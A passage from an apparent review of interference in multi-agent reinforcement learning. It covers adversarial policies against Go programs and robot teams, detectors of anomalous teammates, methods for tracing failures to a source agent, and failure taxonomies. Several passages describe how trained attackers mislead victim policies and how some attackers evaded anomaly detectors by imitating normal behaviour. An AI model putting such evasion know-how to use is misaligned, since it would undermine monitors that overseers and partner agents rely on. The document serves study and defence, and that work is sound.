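In both cases, the adversary's behaviour leads the victim into situations that were rare in its training and that its network handles badly. Both therefore count as interference, but only the robot experiments separate the effect of seeing the adversary from the effect of its physical presence.

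The Go result also shows that the problem extends beyond the robot games. Wang and colleagues point out that in those games a small change in the victim's actions is often enough to lose, whereas KataGo has to choose a clearly wrong move. KataGo can also check its choice by looking ahead. More search did help, but the search uses the same network to evaluate positions, so if the network rates the ring as safe, looking further ahead may only confirm the mistake.

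### A misleading teammate

Cooperative teams might be easier to mislead, because their members depend on each other. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) replaced one member of a trained team with an adversary and froze the others' policies. The adversary had access to the full state during training but only to its own observations afterwards, and it never had access to the victims' networks or rewards.

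The researchers trained it to influence its teammates as well as to make the team fail. A common measure of how closely two agents' behaviour is connected is mutual information:

$$I(a_\alpha; a_\nu) = H(a_\nu) - H(a_\nu \mid a_\alpha)$$

H(a_ν) is the uncertainty about the victim's next action, and H(a_ν | a_α) is the uncertainty that remains once the adversary's action is known. Mutual information, the difference between them, doesn't show which agent is influencing the other. An adversary that adapted to its teammates would make their actions easier to predict from its own, and so score highly without changing what they do. Li and colleagues therefore used a measure that leaves out H(a_ν | a_α). When they rewarded mutual information instead, the attack often did less damage than one with no reward for influence.

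They tested the adversary in a team of ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. The adversary earned more reward the farther apart the robots were, so it could gain reward just by driving away. Adversaries trained with four older methods did this, and the other robots gathered as usual. When the adversary was trained with the new method, one robot left the group and joined it. The other eight still gathered, so the failure was modest, but the robot's departure is clear evidence that the adversary misled a victim.

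In simulation, the new method did the most damage in 10 of 12 tasks. In one of them, a StarCraft battle of ten marines against eleven, the adversary's movements split its teammates into two groups, and some came under fire while the rest were still on their way. The teammates also spread their shots over several enemies instead of defeating them one at a time.

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that the team may fail only because it has lost an ally. In their experiments, making one team member act at random greatly increased the failure rate. Gleave and colleagues had avoided cooperative tasks for a similar reason, since even the best policy can fail if a partner refuses to cooperate.

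The objection doesn't explain why the new method beat the older ones, because the older methods also took one member away from the team. But direct sabotage may account for some of that advantage. In six of the 12 tasks, the agents control joints of a single simulated body, so an adversary can slow the body down without misleading the other agents. The experiments would need a masked version of the victims to separate the two effects.

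### Bystanders

Peng and colleagues removed the lost ally from the experiment. Their adversaries are neutral agents, which belong to neither side and don't take part in the victims' task. In StarCraft they are extra units that don't attack the victims, and in a driving simulator they are other cars. The StarCraft victims had trained beside neutral units that moved at random, so they had already encountered such units. The table shows how often the victims succeeded.

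| Task | No attack | With adversarial bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| One marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large walker against 30 small creatures | 100% | 10% |
| Eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed team of ten against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Three cars on a highway | 100% | 12% |
| One car at an intersection | 72% | 28% |

These effects are among the largest in any of the studies, and the bystanders caused them without fighting for either side. The table can't show how they did it. Peng and colleagues write of misleading the victims, but they included no masking test. Some victims may have chosen badly, but others may have had no good choice left, since a neutral unit can block a retreat and three adversarial cars can box in a fourth.

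As in the running game, retraining helped with one problem and created another. Victims that trained against three fixed adversaries won 80% of their games under attack, up from none, but their win rate without an attack fell from 95% to 35%. (The paper's text and table name different StarCraft maps for this test.) A defence designed for two-player games kept the single marine's win rate at 82% under attack, but this fell to 38% after the adversaries trained again and their number changed.

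### Do worst-case opponents matter in ordinary use?

These results may not apply to ordinary partners, which aren't trained to make other agents fail. Some of the evidence supports this doubt. In two of the robot games, opponents that behaved very strangely but hadn't trained against that specific victim lost almost every time. The rings that defeat KataGo seldom occur in natural games.

There is also a mathematical limit on the harm that a small change in behaviour can do. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, consider an attacker with only partial control of the other agent. At each step the agent follows the adversarial policy with probability ε and behaves normally otherwise. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the victim's expected return V changes by at most

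$$|\Delta V| \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the victim can lose at most 2 points out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99, which gives later rewards much more weight, the limit is 200 points out of a possible 100, so it guarantees nothing. Longer tasks give a rare deviation more chances to occur and more time to do damage. An agent that deviates in 1% of steps will have done so at least once in 63% of runs of 100 steps.

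The limit depends on how much the behaviour changes, not on anyone's intentions, so it also applies to a harmless new partner. In the door example, A would lose only 1.5 points if robot B entered with probability 0.15 instead of 0.1. But new partners often differ by much more than that. When B's probability rose to 0.8, A lost 21 points, although nobody had trained B to exploit A.

An adversary doesn't have to behave as bizarrely as the blocker on the ground. In simulated sumo, Liu and colleagues trained adversaries that won as often as unrestricted ones while the game looked much closer to normal, so an observer might mistake them for ordinary opponents.

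People also look for weaknesses without meaning harm, as some players did in Carroll and colleagues' cooking experiment. Wu and others knew that Go programs misjudged rings of stones before anyone trained an adversary to aim for them. Once the attack was public, human players used it against several programs.

Such a weakness barely shows in average results. Suppose a program meets a dangerous position in one game out of 1,000 and always loses that game. Its win rate falls by no more than 0.1 percentage points, and a test of 100 games has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. But an opponent that knows the position can bring it about repeatedly. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

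An adversary's win rate is therefore a lower bound on how badly a victim can do, since a better adversary might win more often. It doesn't measure how often the victim will fail with ordinary partners. That would require recording how often such partners create the same situations, and of the systems above, only Go has even a rough figure.

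## How can one find where interference happens and which agent began it?

Masking shows whether observing another agent makes a policy fail, but an experimenter must first choose which agent to hide and in which situation. This is easy in a two-agent game, but a warehouse with 50 robots has 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs to test in every part of the building. Several methods therefore search records of ordinary operation for places where another agent affects a policy, or for the agent that started a failure.

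### Comparing rewards with and without the other agent

CQ-learning (coordinating Q-learning) looks for the places. De Hauwere, Vrancx and Nowé introduced it in 2010 in *Learning Multi-Agent State Space Representations*. It extends ordinary Q-learning and works as follows:

1. The agent learns the task alone. Its state is just its own position, and it remembers what reward to expect for each action in each position.
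2. It then works among other agents and keeps a list of the latest rewards for each position and action. A t-test checks whether they differ from what it expects.
3. If they do, the agent marks the position and starts sorting its rewards by where the other agent was at the time.
4. If the difference appears only when the other agent is in certain places, the agent adds those combinations to its table as new states, with their own values. Everywhere else, it goes on ignoring the other agent.

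The t-test compares the average reward x̄ with the expected reward μ, relative to how much the n rewards vary (s is their standard deviation). Suppose that moving into a tunnel always gave a reward of 0 when the agent was alone. Among its last 20 attempts, 15 gave 0 and five ended in a collision and gave −10. Then

$$t = \frac{\bar x - \mu}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{-2.5 - 0}{4.44/\sqrt{20}} = -2.5$$

If nothing had changed, a t value below −1.73 would occur less than 5% of the time, so the agent marks the position. With only two collisions in 20 attempts, t would be −1.45 and the agent would not mark it, so rare conflicts take longer to find.

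The sorting step keeps the agent from attributing every drop in reward to other agents. For example, a wet patch on the floor would also lower a robot's reward, but it would do so regardless of where the other robot was.

### The tunnel

In one test task, two agents must go through a narrow tunnel to reach the same goal. On a map with 25 cells, an agent that always observes both positions must learn 25 × 25 = 625 states. A CQ-learning agent keeps its own 25 positions and adds only the few combinations in which the other agent makes a difference.

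The CQ-learning agent therefore has much less to learn. In most of the 625 states, the best action is the same as when the agent is alone, but a fully informed agent has to learn this separately for each state. With enough training, the fully informed agent should do at least as well as the CQ-learning agent.

Agents can't always learn alone first. In De Hauwere, Vrancx and Nowé's *Adaptive State Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2011), the agents start together and use their own early experience as the baseline. Each agent keeps its first 60 rewards for each position and action in one list and its latest 60 in another. If the latest rewards are significantly lower, and the most recent one is lower still, the agent records where the others are. The paper calls these situations conflict states, in which an agent has to take another agent into account to act well.

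This test works only if the agents rarely meet at first. De Hauwere and colleagues argue that this is the case because the agents initially move at random, and they start to meet as they settle on the same short routes. If they collided as often at the beginning as later, the baseline would already include the collisions and the test would detect nothing.

Each conflict state also has a confidence value, which rises when the same combination of positions comes up again and falls when the agent is in the same position but the others are elsewhere. If the value falls too low, the agent drops the state. This removed most of the conflict states that came from a single random move. On a larger map with three agents, the conflict states that remained were around the entrance of the tunnel, where collisions were most likely. The agents found collision-free routes on all four maps, and found them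 faster than the other methods tested.

The larger map also shows how quickly full observation becomes impractical. The paper reports 3,025 joint states for this map, which is 55², the correct number for two agents. With three agents there are 55³, or 166,375, as a later paper on the same task reports.

### When the cost comes later

CQ-learning detects conflicts using only immediate rewards. Suppose two robots enter a long corridor from opposite ends and collide in the middle. CQ-learning would mark the conflict in the middle, where the reward drops. But the useful decision was whether to enter the corridor, several steps before anything went wrong.

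*Solving Delayed Coordination Problems in MAS* (De Hauwere, Vrancx and Nowé, 2011) addresses this with FCQ-learning (the F stands for "future"), which tests the agent's Q-values instead of its rewards. Because Q-values include later rewards, a collision first lowers the value of the cell where it happens, then the value of the cell before it, and eventually the value of entering the corridor. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a sample with an expected distribution, detects when a value differs from what the agent learned alone.

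A changed value doesn't prove that another agent is responsible. When the researchers lowered the reward at the goal to demonstrate the test, it raised an alarm next to the goal first and then in cell after cell back to the start. An alarm therefore only starts a second step, in which the agent notes the other agent's position each time it is in the cell where the alarm occurred, and adds up the reward it collects from then until the end of the episode. A Friedman test, which compares several groups of results, checks whether these totals depend on the other agent's position. For example, a robot in front of the corridor might go on to collect 20 when the other robot is far away, but only 10 when the other robot is about to enter from the opposite end.

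The full paper, which Vrancx, Knudson and Grześ (2011) published in *Proceedings of the Adaptive and Learning Agents Workshop 2011*, tests the method on four maps with 50 runs each. On the map with the corridor, FCQ-learning found shorter routes and earned more reward than agents that always observed each other's positions. An older method, which uses immediate rewards to learn when to check on the other agent, learned nothing useful there. The experiments didn't include CQ-learning on this map, so the claim that it fails there is a fairly safe inference from how it works.

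An agent can detect a conflict and still fail to resolve it. When an FCQ agent updates the value of a conflict state, it uses the value it learned for its next position alone, as if the other agent would be gone by then. With three agents, this assumption is often wrong, and the method performed worse. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Interactions by Negotiation and Knowledge Transfer*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2015) object that agents in a conflict state still choose whatever is best for themselves, which can lead to more collisions. Their own method has the agents negotiate, but it doesn't reliably identify which ones are involved. An agent that detects a conflict adds to its state the positions of all the agents that detected one, including some it doesn't need to coordinate with.

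These methods provide a short list of situations in which masking would be worth trying, but they don't show how the other agent did the harm. A robot that blocks the tunnel and a robot whose appearance makes others turn away from it both lower the reward, so both produce a conflict state.

### Which agent is behaving unusually?

If an agent starts to misbehave, its teammates may be able to tell. In *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023) gave each agent one neural network for each teammate. Each network learns from 20,000 normal episodes to predict that teammate's next action, using only what the observing agent can see. A team of ten needs 90 networks.

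The observer then scores each action the teammate takes. If p(a) is the predicted probability of action a, the normality score after t steps is

$$c_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{l=1}^{t} \log\frac{p_l(a_l)}{\max_{a} p_l(a)}$$

The score is 0 if the teammate always does what the observer considers most likely, and it falls with each surprising action. Dividing by the largest probability means an action counts as surprising only if the observer was confident the teammate would do something else. If the observer considers all actions equally likely, any action scores 0. When the score falls below a threshold, the observer reports the teammate.

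In the door example, the old robot B entered with probability 0.1, so staying put scores 0 and entering scores log(0.1/0.9), or −2.2. The old B averages −0.22, while the new B, which enters with probability 0.8, averages −1.76. A could notice this difference within a few meetings.

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector on attacks that took over one agent's actions or falsified its observations. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was at least 0.999 in two StarCraft tasks and at least 0.96 in a game in which three agents hunt a fourth. In a food-collecting game, it was 0.979 for attacks on actions and 0.873 for attacks on observations. In the larger StarCraft task, the detector caught attacks in fewer than ten steps on average, in episodes of up to 150 steps, with almost no false alarms.

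Kazari and colleagues also trained attackers to evade the detector. In most tasks, an attacker could stay hidden only by behaving much like the agent it had replaced, and then it did little damage. The exception was the food-collecting game, where an attacker did as much harm as an unrestricted one and the detector caught it only about 20% of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents observe too little of what their teammates respond to, or because the task depends on such precise cooperation that a small deviation ruins it.

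Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies to each joint. The observer now predicts a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. If the prediction is right, the score for an action made up of d numbers has an average of −d/2 and a variance of d/2, whatever the situation. An alarm therefore needs only to detect a lasting shift away from a known average. It does this with a running total, called CUSUM:

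$$C_t = \max\Big(0,\; C_{t-1} + \frac{m - z_t}{\sigma} - w\Big)$$

Here z_t is the latest score, m and σ are its normal average and standard deviation, and w is an allowance for ordinary variation. For a robot with four joint forces, m is −2 and σ is 1.41. With w = 0.5, a single score of −5 adds 1.6 to the total, which soon shrinks if the following scores are normal. Four such scores in a row bring the total to 6.5 and set off an alarm with a threshold of 5. A second total detects behaviour that is suspiciously close to the prediction. Against the most damaging attacks, the AUC was above 0.95 in all four test environments.

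These detectors flag unusual behaviour, which needn't be harmful or even faulty. The new B at the door works as its makers intended. A newcomer that always waits might also be reported if A's old partners used to go first. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a defence against policies with a hidden malicious trigger, deals with the same problem. It reacts only after a deviation has persisted for a while, since a policy can look different just because the agents around it have changed.

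Other detectors use the messages agents send each other. *BARD-MARL* (2026) covers traffic lights that have learned to communicate. It combines a trust score based on their communication with a summary of each light's policy, and ranks the lights by how anomalous they are. But the top-ranked agent in such a list may only be reacting to another agent's mistake.

### Tracing a failure back to its source

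In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) try to identify the agent whose deviation began a failure. They call this agent Patient-0, after the first case in an epidemic. Their method first finds the agent whose policy becomes unstable earliest, then checks whether another agent caused the instability.

The first part measures how sensitive a policy is to small changes in its observation. Let a* be the action the policy currently prefers given observation o. The quantity

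$$J(o) = -\log \pi(a^* \mid o)$$

is small when the policy is sure of a* and grows as it becomes less sure. The method changes the observation by a small amount η and compares the new value of J with a straight-line forecast based on its slope:

$$\mathcal{L} = J(o+\eta) - \big[J(o) + \nabla J(o)^{\top}\eta\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^{\top}\,\nabla^2 J(o)\,\eta$$

The difference 𝓛, called the Taylor remainder, depends on how sharply J curves. Suppose a policy chooses "go" with probability 0.9, so J is 0.11. Based on the slope, a tiny change in the camera image should raise J to 0.12. If the probability of "go" instead drops to 0.5, J is 0.69 and the remainder is 0.57. The policy is then in a fragile state, where noise in the image could change its decision.

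Fault-free episodes establish the normal range of 𝓛 for each agent. In a failed episode, the agent whose 𝓛 leaves its normal range earliest is the first to suspect of starting the interference.

This suspect can be innocent. Shefin and colleagues compare the process to dominoes, where the one that someone pushed may topple slowly while another further down the line falls dramatically. The second part of the method therefore works backwards from the suspect, using the critic. In some training methods, agent i's critic estimates i's future reward, Q_i, from the state and everyone's actions. One can then calculate how that estimate would change if agent j had acted slightly differently:

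$$g_{ij} = \frac{\partial(-Q_i)}{\partial a_j}, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2(-Q_i)}{\partial a_j^2}, \qquad D_{ij} = g_{ij}^{\top} H_{ij}\, g_{ij}$$

The first derivative g measures how strongly j's action affects i's prospects. The second derivative H measures whether the effect gets stronger or weaker as j deviates further, and D measures this in the direction in which i is most sensitive. Suppose j's action is a single number and g = 2. Based on g alone, agent i should lose about 1 point if j deviates by 0.5. The loss rises to 1 + ½ × 3 × 0.25, or about 1.4, if H = 3, and falls to about 0.6 if H = −3.

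For each possible culprit j, the method adds up how far j's own sensitivity was from normal in the steps before the alarm, counting only the steps in which its effect on i was accelerating:

$$I_{j\to i} = \sum_{t} \omega(t_1 - t)\;\mathbb{1}\{D_{ij}^{t} > 0\}\;\big|\mathcal{L}_j^{t} - E[\mathcal{L}_j]\big|$$

The weight ω is larger for steps closer to the alarm at time t₁, and the indicator 𝟙 is 1 when D is positive and 0 otherwise. The method moves to the agent with the highest total, repeats the calculation from there, and stops when no other agent has a noticeable influence or when it would return to an agent it has already visited. The sum uses only the sign of D, so a weak influence that accelerates counts as much as a strong one.

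The results go into a contagion graph. Each arrow from one agent to another shows how strong the influence was, how often it was both strong and accelerating, and when it occurred. Each agent's label shows how long its policy stayed unstable.

### The wrong agent raises the alarm

In one example, five agents must spread out over a set of landmarks. The researchers interfered with agent 3 from step 5 to step 8. The first alarm came from agent 1 at step 7, while agent 3's sensitivity stayed comparatively low. Just before the alarm, agents 3, 2 and 0 were all influencing agent 1. The traceback correctly identified agent 3 as the source.

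It makes sense that agent 3 was hard to detect, because the first part of the method measures how a policy responds to its observations, while the simulated failures replaced an agent's action with a very bad one. Agent 3's observations would not have become unusual until they reflected the consequences of its forced actions. Agent 1, however, was observing a teammate move in a way it had rarely seen.

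The table shows how often the method found the right agent. The correction rate covers only cases where an affected agent triggered the alarm before the source did. MADDPG and HATRPO are training algorithms.

| Task | Algorithm | First alarm correct | Correction rate | Correct after traceback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |
| Landmarks, 3 agents | HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% |
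| Landmarks, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks, 5 agents | HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft, 3 against 3 | MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% |
| StarCraft, 3 against 3 | HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

The combined accuracy of 88.2% to 99.4% is far above chance (33% with three agents and 20% with five). But most of that accuracy comes from the first alarm, which was already right in 84% to 99% of cases. Errors like the one in the agent 3 example are a minority of cases, and with five agents the traceback corrected fewer than half of them.

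The table's figures for StarCraft with MADDPG are hard to reconcile. The first alarm was wrong in 16% of cases, and correcting 70.8% of those would raise the accuracy to about 95%, but the reported accuracy is 88.2%. Either most of the errors were of some other kind, or the traceback also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. The paper's text also gives the highest correction rate in StarCraft as 76.9%, but the corresponding table entry is 67.7%.

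Shefin and colleagues don't compare their method with another, because earlier detectors, such as the one by Kazari and colleagues, don't try to identify the first agent to fail. But anyone who can calculate the slope of a policy also has the policy, so a simpler alternative is to check whether the policy would have chosen each action. An agent forced to take terrible actions should fail this check at once. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much the more elaborate method adds for this kind of fault.

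### Does the influence measure predict harm?

The researchers also tested whether the critic's derivatives identify dangerous moments. They attacked the same agent in two otherwise identical episodes, once when the agent's influence on a particular teammate was strong and accelerating, and once when it was weak and not accelerating. The table shows how often the attack during strong, accelerating influence had the greater effect, where 50% would be chance.

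| Task | Algorithm | Teammate's policy unstable for longer | Larger loss of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, 3 agents | MADDPG | 77.7% | 48.4% |
| Landmarks, 3 agents | HATRPO | 74.0% | 62.3% |
| Landmarks, 5 agents | MADDPG | 71.3% | 51.2% |
| Landmarks, 5 agents | HATRPO | 82.4% | 56.6% |
| StarCraft, 3 against 3 | MADDPG | 54.5% | 47.7% |
| StarCraft, 3 against 3 | HATRPO | 59.7% | 52.7% |

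The measure predicts instability fairly well in the landmark tasks, but little better than chance in StarCraft with MADDPG. The StarCraft result is based on 600 comparisons. If these were independent, the result would be about two standard errors above chance, but they come from only 100 base episodes, so the uncertainty is larger.

The last column matters more for interference. Shefin and colleagues conclude that instability reveals weaknesses that can't be seen in reward. But the numbers are also consistent with a policy becoming more sensitive for a while without acting any worse. With MADDPG, attacks at the supposedly critical moments reduced the team's reward more in only about half of cases. Interference requires a harmful or wasteful action, and a sensitive policy may still choose a good action.

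### What if no agent is faulty?

These experiments contain real interference. The researchers injected no fault into agent 1, but its policy became unstable because agent 3 behaved unusually. However, they injected every fault themselves, one per episode, so there was always exactly one correct answer. They acknowledge that their method assumes a single source.

Much of the interference in ordinary use has no such source. When robot A drives into the new robot B at the door, A's observation is the same as one it met in training, and its policy hasn't changed. The remainder 𝓛 depends only on the observation and the policy, so it has its normal value and the method raises no alarm. The method could only detect A's mistake later, if the collision put A in an unfamiliar situation. The detector by Kazari and colleagues would at least flag the change in B's behaviour.

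The blocked doorway is an even harder case. Both robots would have got through if either had waited, so naming one as the source of the interference would be arbitrary.

In such cases, it is more useful to ask how much of an action's effect came through other agents' responses to it. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) defines this quantity without assuming that anyone is at fault. In its main example, an AI system suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can overrule it. A different suggestion might have saved the patient because it was a better treatment, or only because it would have led the clinician to overrule it.

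To separate these, they compare three versions of events. The same idea applies to the forklift that stops in an aisle, after which a robot turns into a dead end and misses its delivery:

1. In the first version, the forklift drives on, and one works out what the robot would have done.
2. The second is what really happened.
3. In the third, the forklift stops as it really did, but the robot carries out its actions from the first version, as if the forklift had driven on.

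The difference between the results of the second and third versions is the part of the effect that went through the robot's response. If the robot makes its delivery in the third version, there was room to pass and its own reaction caused the failure. If it runs into the forklift, the aisle was blocked. This test resembles masking, but it changes the robot's actions directly instead of hiding part of its input.

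It is difficult to know what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, because two models of the world can fit every observation and still predict different outcomes. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the answer is unique if chance events affect the outcome in a consistent order, an assumption they call noise monotonicity. In a simulation, one can rerun the episode with the same random numbers and a different action. In a real hospital or warehouse, nobody can check the assumption directly.

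In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) divide the total effect of an action into parts. In one simulated case, the treatment failed after the clinician followed the AI's advice at step 10 and chose mechanical ventilation. Had the clinician instead given a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. About 37 of those percentage points came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and about 45 came from the direct effect of the change on the patient's condition.

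The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, then divides the 37 points between the two decision-makers. It averages what each one adds to the effect over every order in which they could be counted. Suppose the effect would be 20 points if only the clinician's later actions changed, 5 if only the AI's did, and 37 if both did. The clinician adds 20 when counted first and 32 when counted second, for an average of 26. The AI adds 5 when counted first and 17 when counted second, for an average of 11. The shares always add up to the total, even when much of the effect comes from the two acting together.

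With this method, someone still has to choose which action to examine and what to compare it with. At the blocked doorway, the robots would have got through if either A or B had waited, so the method can describe each robot's part in the failure but doesn't show which one was to blame.

### When several explanations are right

Researchers who study teams of language models face the same problem in written logs. They often define the cause of a failure as the earliest step, by any agent, that would have led to success if corrected. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that the best earlier methods found this step less than 15% of the time on a demanding benchmark. Its own method also uses Shapley values to divide blame among agents and tests suggested repairs by simulating their outcomes.

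Some of those errors may come from requiring a single answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a task often has several good strategies, so experts with different strategies in mind can reasonably blame different steps, and therefore different agents. It proposes identifying a set of plausible steps, each with a reason. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also allows for several causes, estimating how much each earlier action contributed to system-wide risk.

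For a collision after a sensor failure, it is probably right to name a single source, because an engineer will want to know which robot to repair. For the two robots in the doorway, a list of both decisions to enter is more accurate. The engineer can then choose which decision to change, since changing either one would have let both robots through.

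## How are these failures classified?

An engineer can't tell what to change just from knowing which agent began a failure. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on teams of language models, separates finding the responsible agent or step from identifying the type of failure and the mechanism that triggered it. Researchers have classified failures by how an agent's model of its world breaks down, by the agents' objectives, by which part of the design was inadequate, and by whether an action deprived someone of information.

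### How an agent's model breaks down

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) defines a multi-agent failure from the perspective of the agent that suffers it. The agent must be able to do well in some circumstances, and its behaviour must harm its own outcome because of what one or more other agents do. Nobody has to intend the harm, and the system as a whole doesn't have to fail.

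The theory behind this definition concerns overoptimisation. An agent usually pursues a metric, a measurable stand-in for its real goal. Under ordinary conditions the metric tracks the goal, but it can stop doing so when the agent pushes the metric to extremes or changes the conditions that linked the two. In a multi-agent system, other agents can also push the metric to extremes. Many learning systems treat the behaviour of others as noise or assume that no opponent exists. Manheim argues that some failures of this kind are unavoidable because every model simplifies the system it describes.

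There are five classes. Accidental steering happens when several agents change the system in ways that at least one of them didn't anticipate. In one of Manheim's models, each agent i controls and sees only its own amount xᵢ, but every agent's goal G depends on the total:

$$G = \begin{cases} a + \sum_i x_i & \text{if } \sum_i x_i \le T \\ a - \sum_i x_i & \text{if } \sum_i x_i > T \end{cases}$$

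Suppose ten fishing fleets share a stock that collapses if the total catch exceeds T = 100. If each fleet catches 9, G is a + 90. If each catches 11, G is a − 110, although each fleet sees only a small improvement in its own catch. Manheim also mentions two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

A coordination failure is a clash between agents whose goals could have been compatible. In Manheim's model, agents bid for shares of a resource from the same budget they need to use it. If two agents have budgets of 10 each, they split the resource equally whether they both bid 1 or both bid 5, but each has 9 left after bidding 1 and only 5 left after bidding 5. Scientists have the same problem when they spend research time on grant applications.

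In adversarial optimisation, an opponent uses its model of the victim to choose situations that the victim's own model handles badly, as when a chess program learns which openings a rival plays worst. In input spoofing and filtering, the opponent adds false evidence, such as fake product reviews, to the data the victim learns from, or hides true evidence. Goal co-option requires more access, because the opponent controls the computer the victim runs on, or something else the victim relies on, and changes the victim's rewards, data or outputs directly.

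Adversarial optimisation and spoofing can look alike. A trader might lure others into buying by making real trades that change the market in a way the others misread, which Manheim classifies as adversarial optimisation. If the trader instead creates false evidence by placing orders and quickly cancelling them, Manheim classifies it as spoofing.

Manheim calls the list conceptually complete, with some exclusions. The examples mostly involve two parties, or several agents that are harmless individually, so they leave out indirect manipulation through a third agent. The list also omits systems that produce the evidence for their own predictions. For example, a program that predicts crime in one district sends more police there, they find more crime, and the program treats this as confirmation of its prediction. Manheim thinks self-play is particularly prone to this problem. Hammond and colleagues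 have the more general reservation that overoptimisation helps explain some multi-agent risks but doesn't neatly fit others.

### What the agents want

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' goals agree. This gives three "failure modes":

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to cooperate.
- **Conflict:** agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other.
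- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where they are supposed to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

Here, two agents have "the same goal" only if they rank all outcomes identically, like teammates who win or lose together. Two agents who want the same prize have different goals if only one can win it.

To illustrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, on different driving conventions. One learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other learned to pull over to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Either convention works if everyone follows it. The training made each model more predictable to drivers who shared its convention, but it made this pair much worse at clearing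 a path.

Seven risk factors can lead to these failures, and Hammond and colleagues note that the factors may overlap and that there may be others:

- **Information asymmetries:** some agents know things that others don't.
- **Network effects:** a small change in one agent, or in who is connected to whom, alters the behaviour of the whole group. Errors that spread from agent to agent belong here.
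- **Selection pressures:** training, or competition for users, favours undesirable behaviour.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents that adapt to one another produce feedback loops, cycles or sudden shifts.
- **Commitment and trust:** agents can't make believable promises, or make threats they can't take back.
- **Emergent agency:** a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has.
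- **Multi-agent security:** having many agents creates new ways to attack and new weaknesses.

Hammond and colleagues list distribution shift under destabilising dynamics. They call the actions and adaptations of other agents a key source of it, and say that single-agent methods often ignore this source or treat it as external to the problem. They consider the shift more worrying when agents have different goals. Agents with the same goal may only need to agree on a convention, for which a common language might be enough, but agents with different goals also need accurate beliefs about what the others will accept. A negotiating agent trained against too narrow a range of opponents could be disastrously overconfident when the stakes are high. The shift may also never end, because developers have a reason to keep adapting their agents to everyone else's.

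### Which part of the design was inadequate

Safety engineers use the words fault, error and failure for different stages of the same event. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, set out this vocabulary in 2004. A failure is a departure from the service a system should deliver. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged cause of the error. A fault can lie dormant for years. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, draws the stages as a repeating chain:

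$$\text{fault} \xrightarrow{\text{activation}} \text{error} \xrightarrow{\text{propagation}} \text{failure} \xrightarrow{\text{causation}} \text{fault} \rightarrow \dots$$

The last arrow leads into another component, for which the first component's failure is a fault.

Altmann and colleagues apply these terms to their coin and doorway simulations. The fault is the mismatch between the designer's goal for the whole system and the rewards and observations given to each agent. The error is the resulting deviation from that goal, and the failure is what an observer notices. In the two-room task, the fault has no effect while an agent is alone. It becomes active when two agents meet at the door. Both then keep choosing a move that can't succeed, so neither reaches its destination.

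They also borrow from ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization that is usually cited by its number, ISO 21448. An older series, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers vehicles that work as designed and are still dangerous. (ISO lists it as due for revision.)

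The standard (ISO, 2022) attributes such hazards to two kinds of "functional insufficiency". An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. For example, a cruise control may follow too closely because nobody fully specified the distance. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation, such as a sensor's short range, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. Either kind leads to hazardous behaviour only when a triggering condition activates it. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a motorway. The system's poor classification is the performance insufficiency, and the circumstances that led to the mistake are the triggering condition.

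A triggering condition need not be anyone's mistake, so the concept is useful when no agent is faulty. In the door example, the triggering condition is the new robot B's behaviour, and robot A's insufficiency is that it was trained on the assumption that its partner usually waits.

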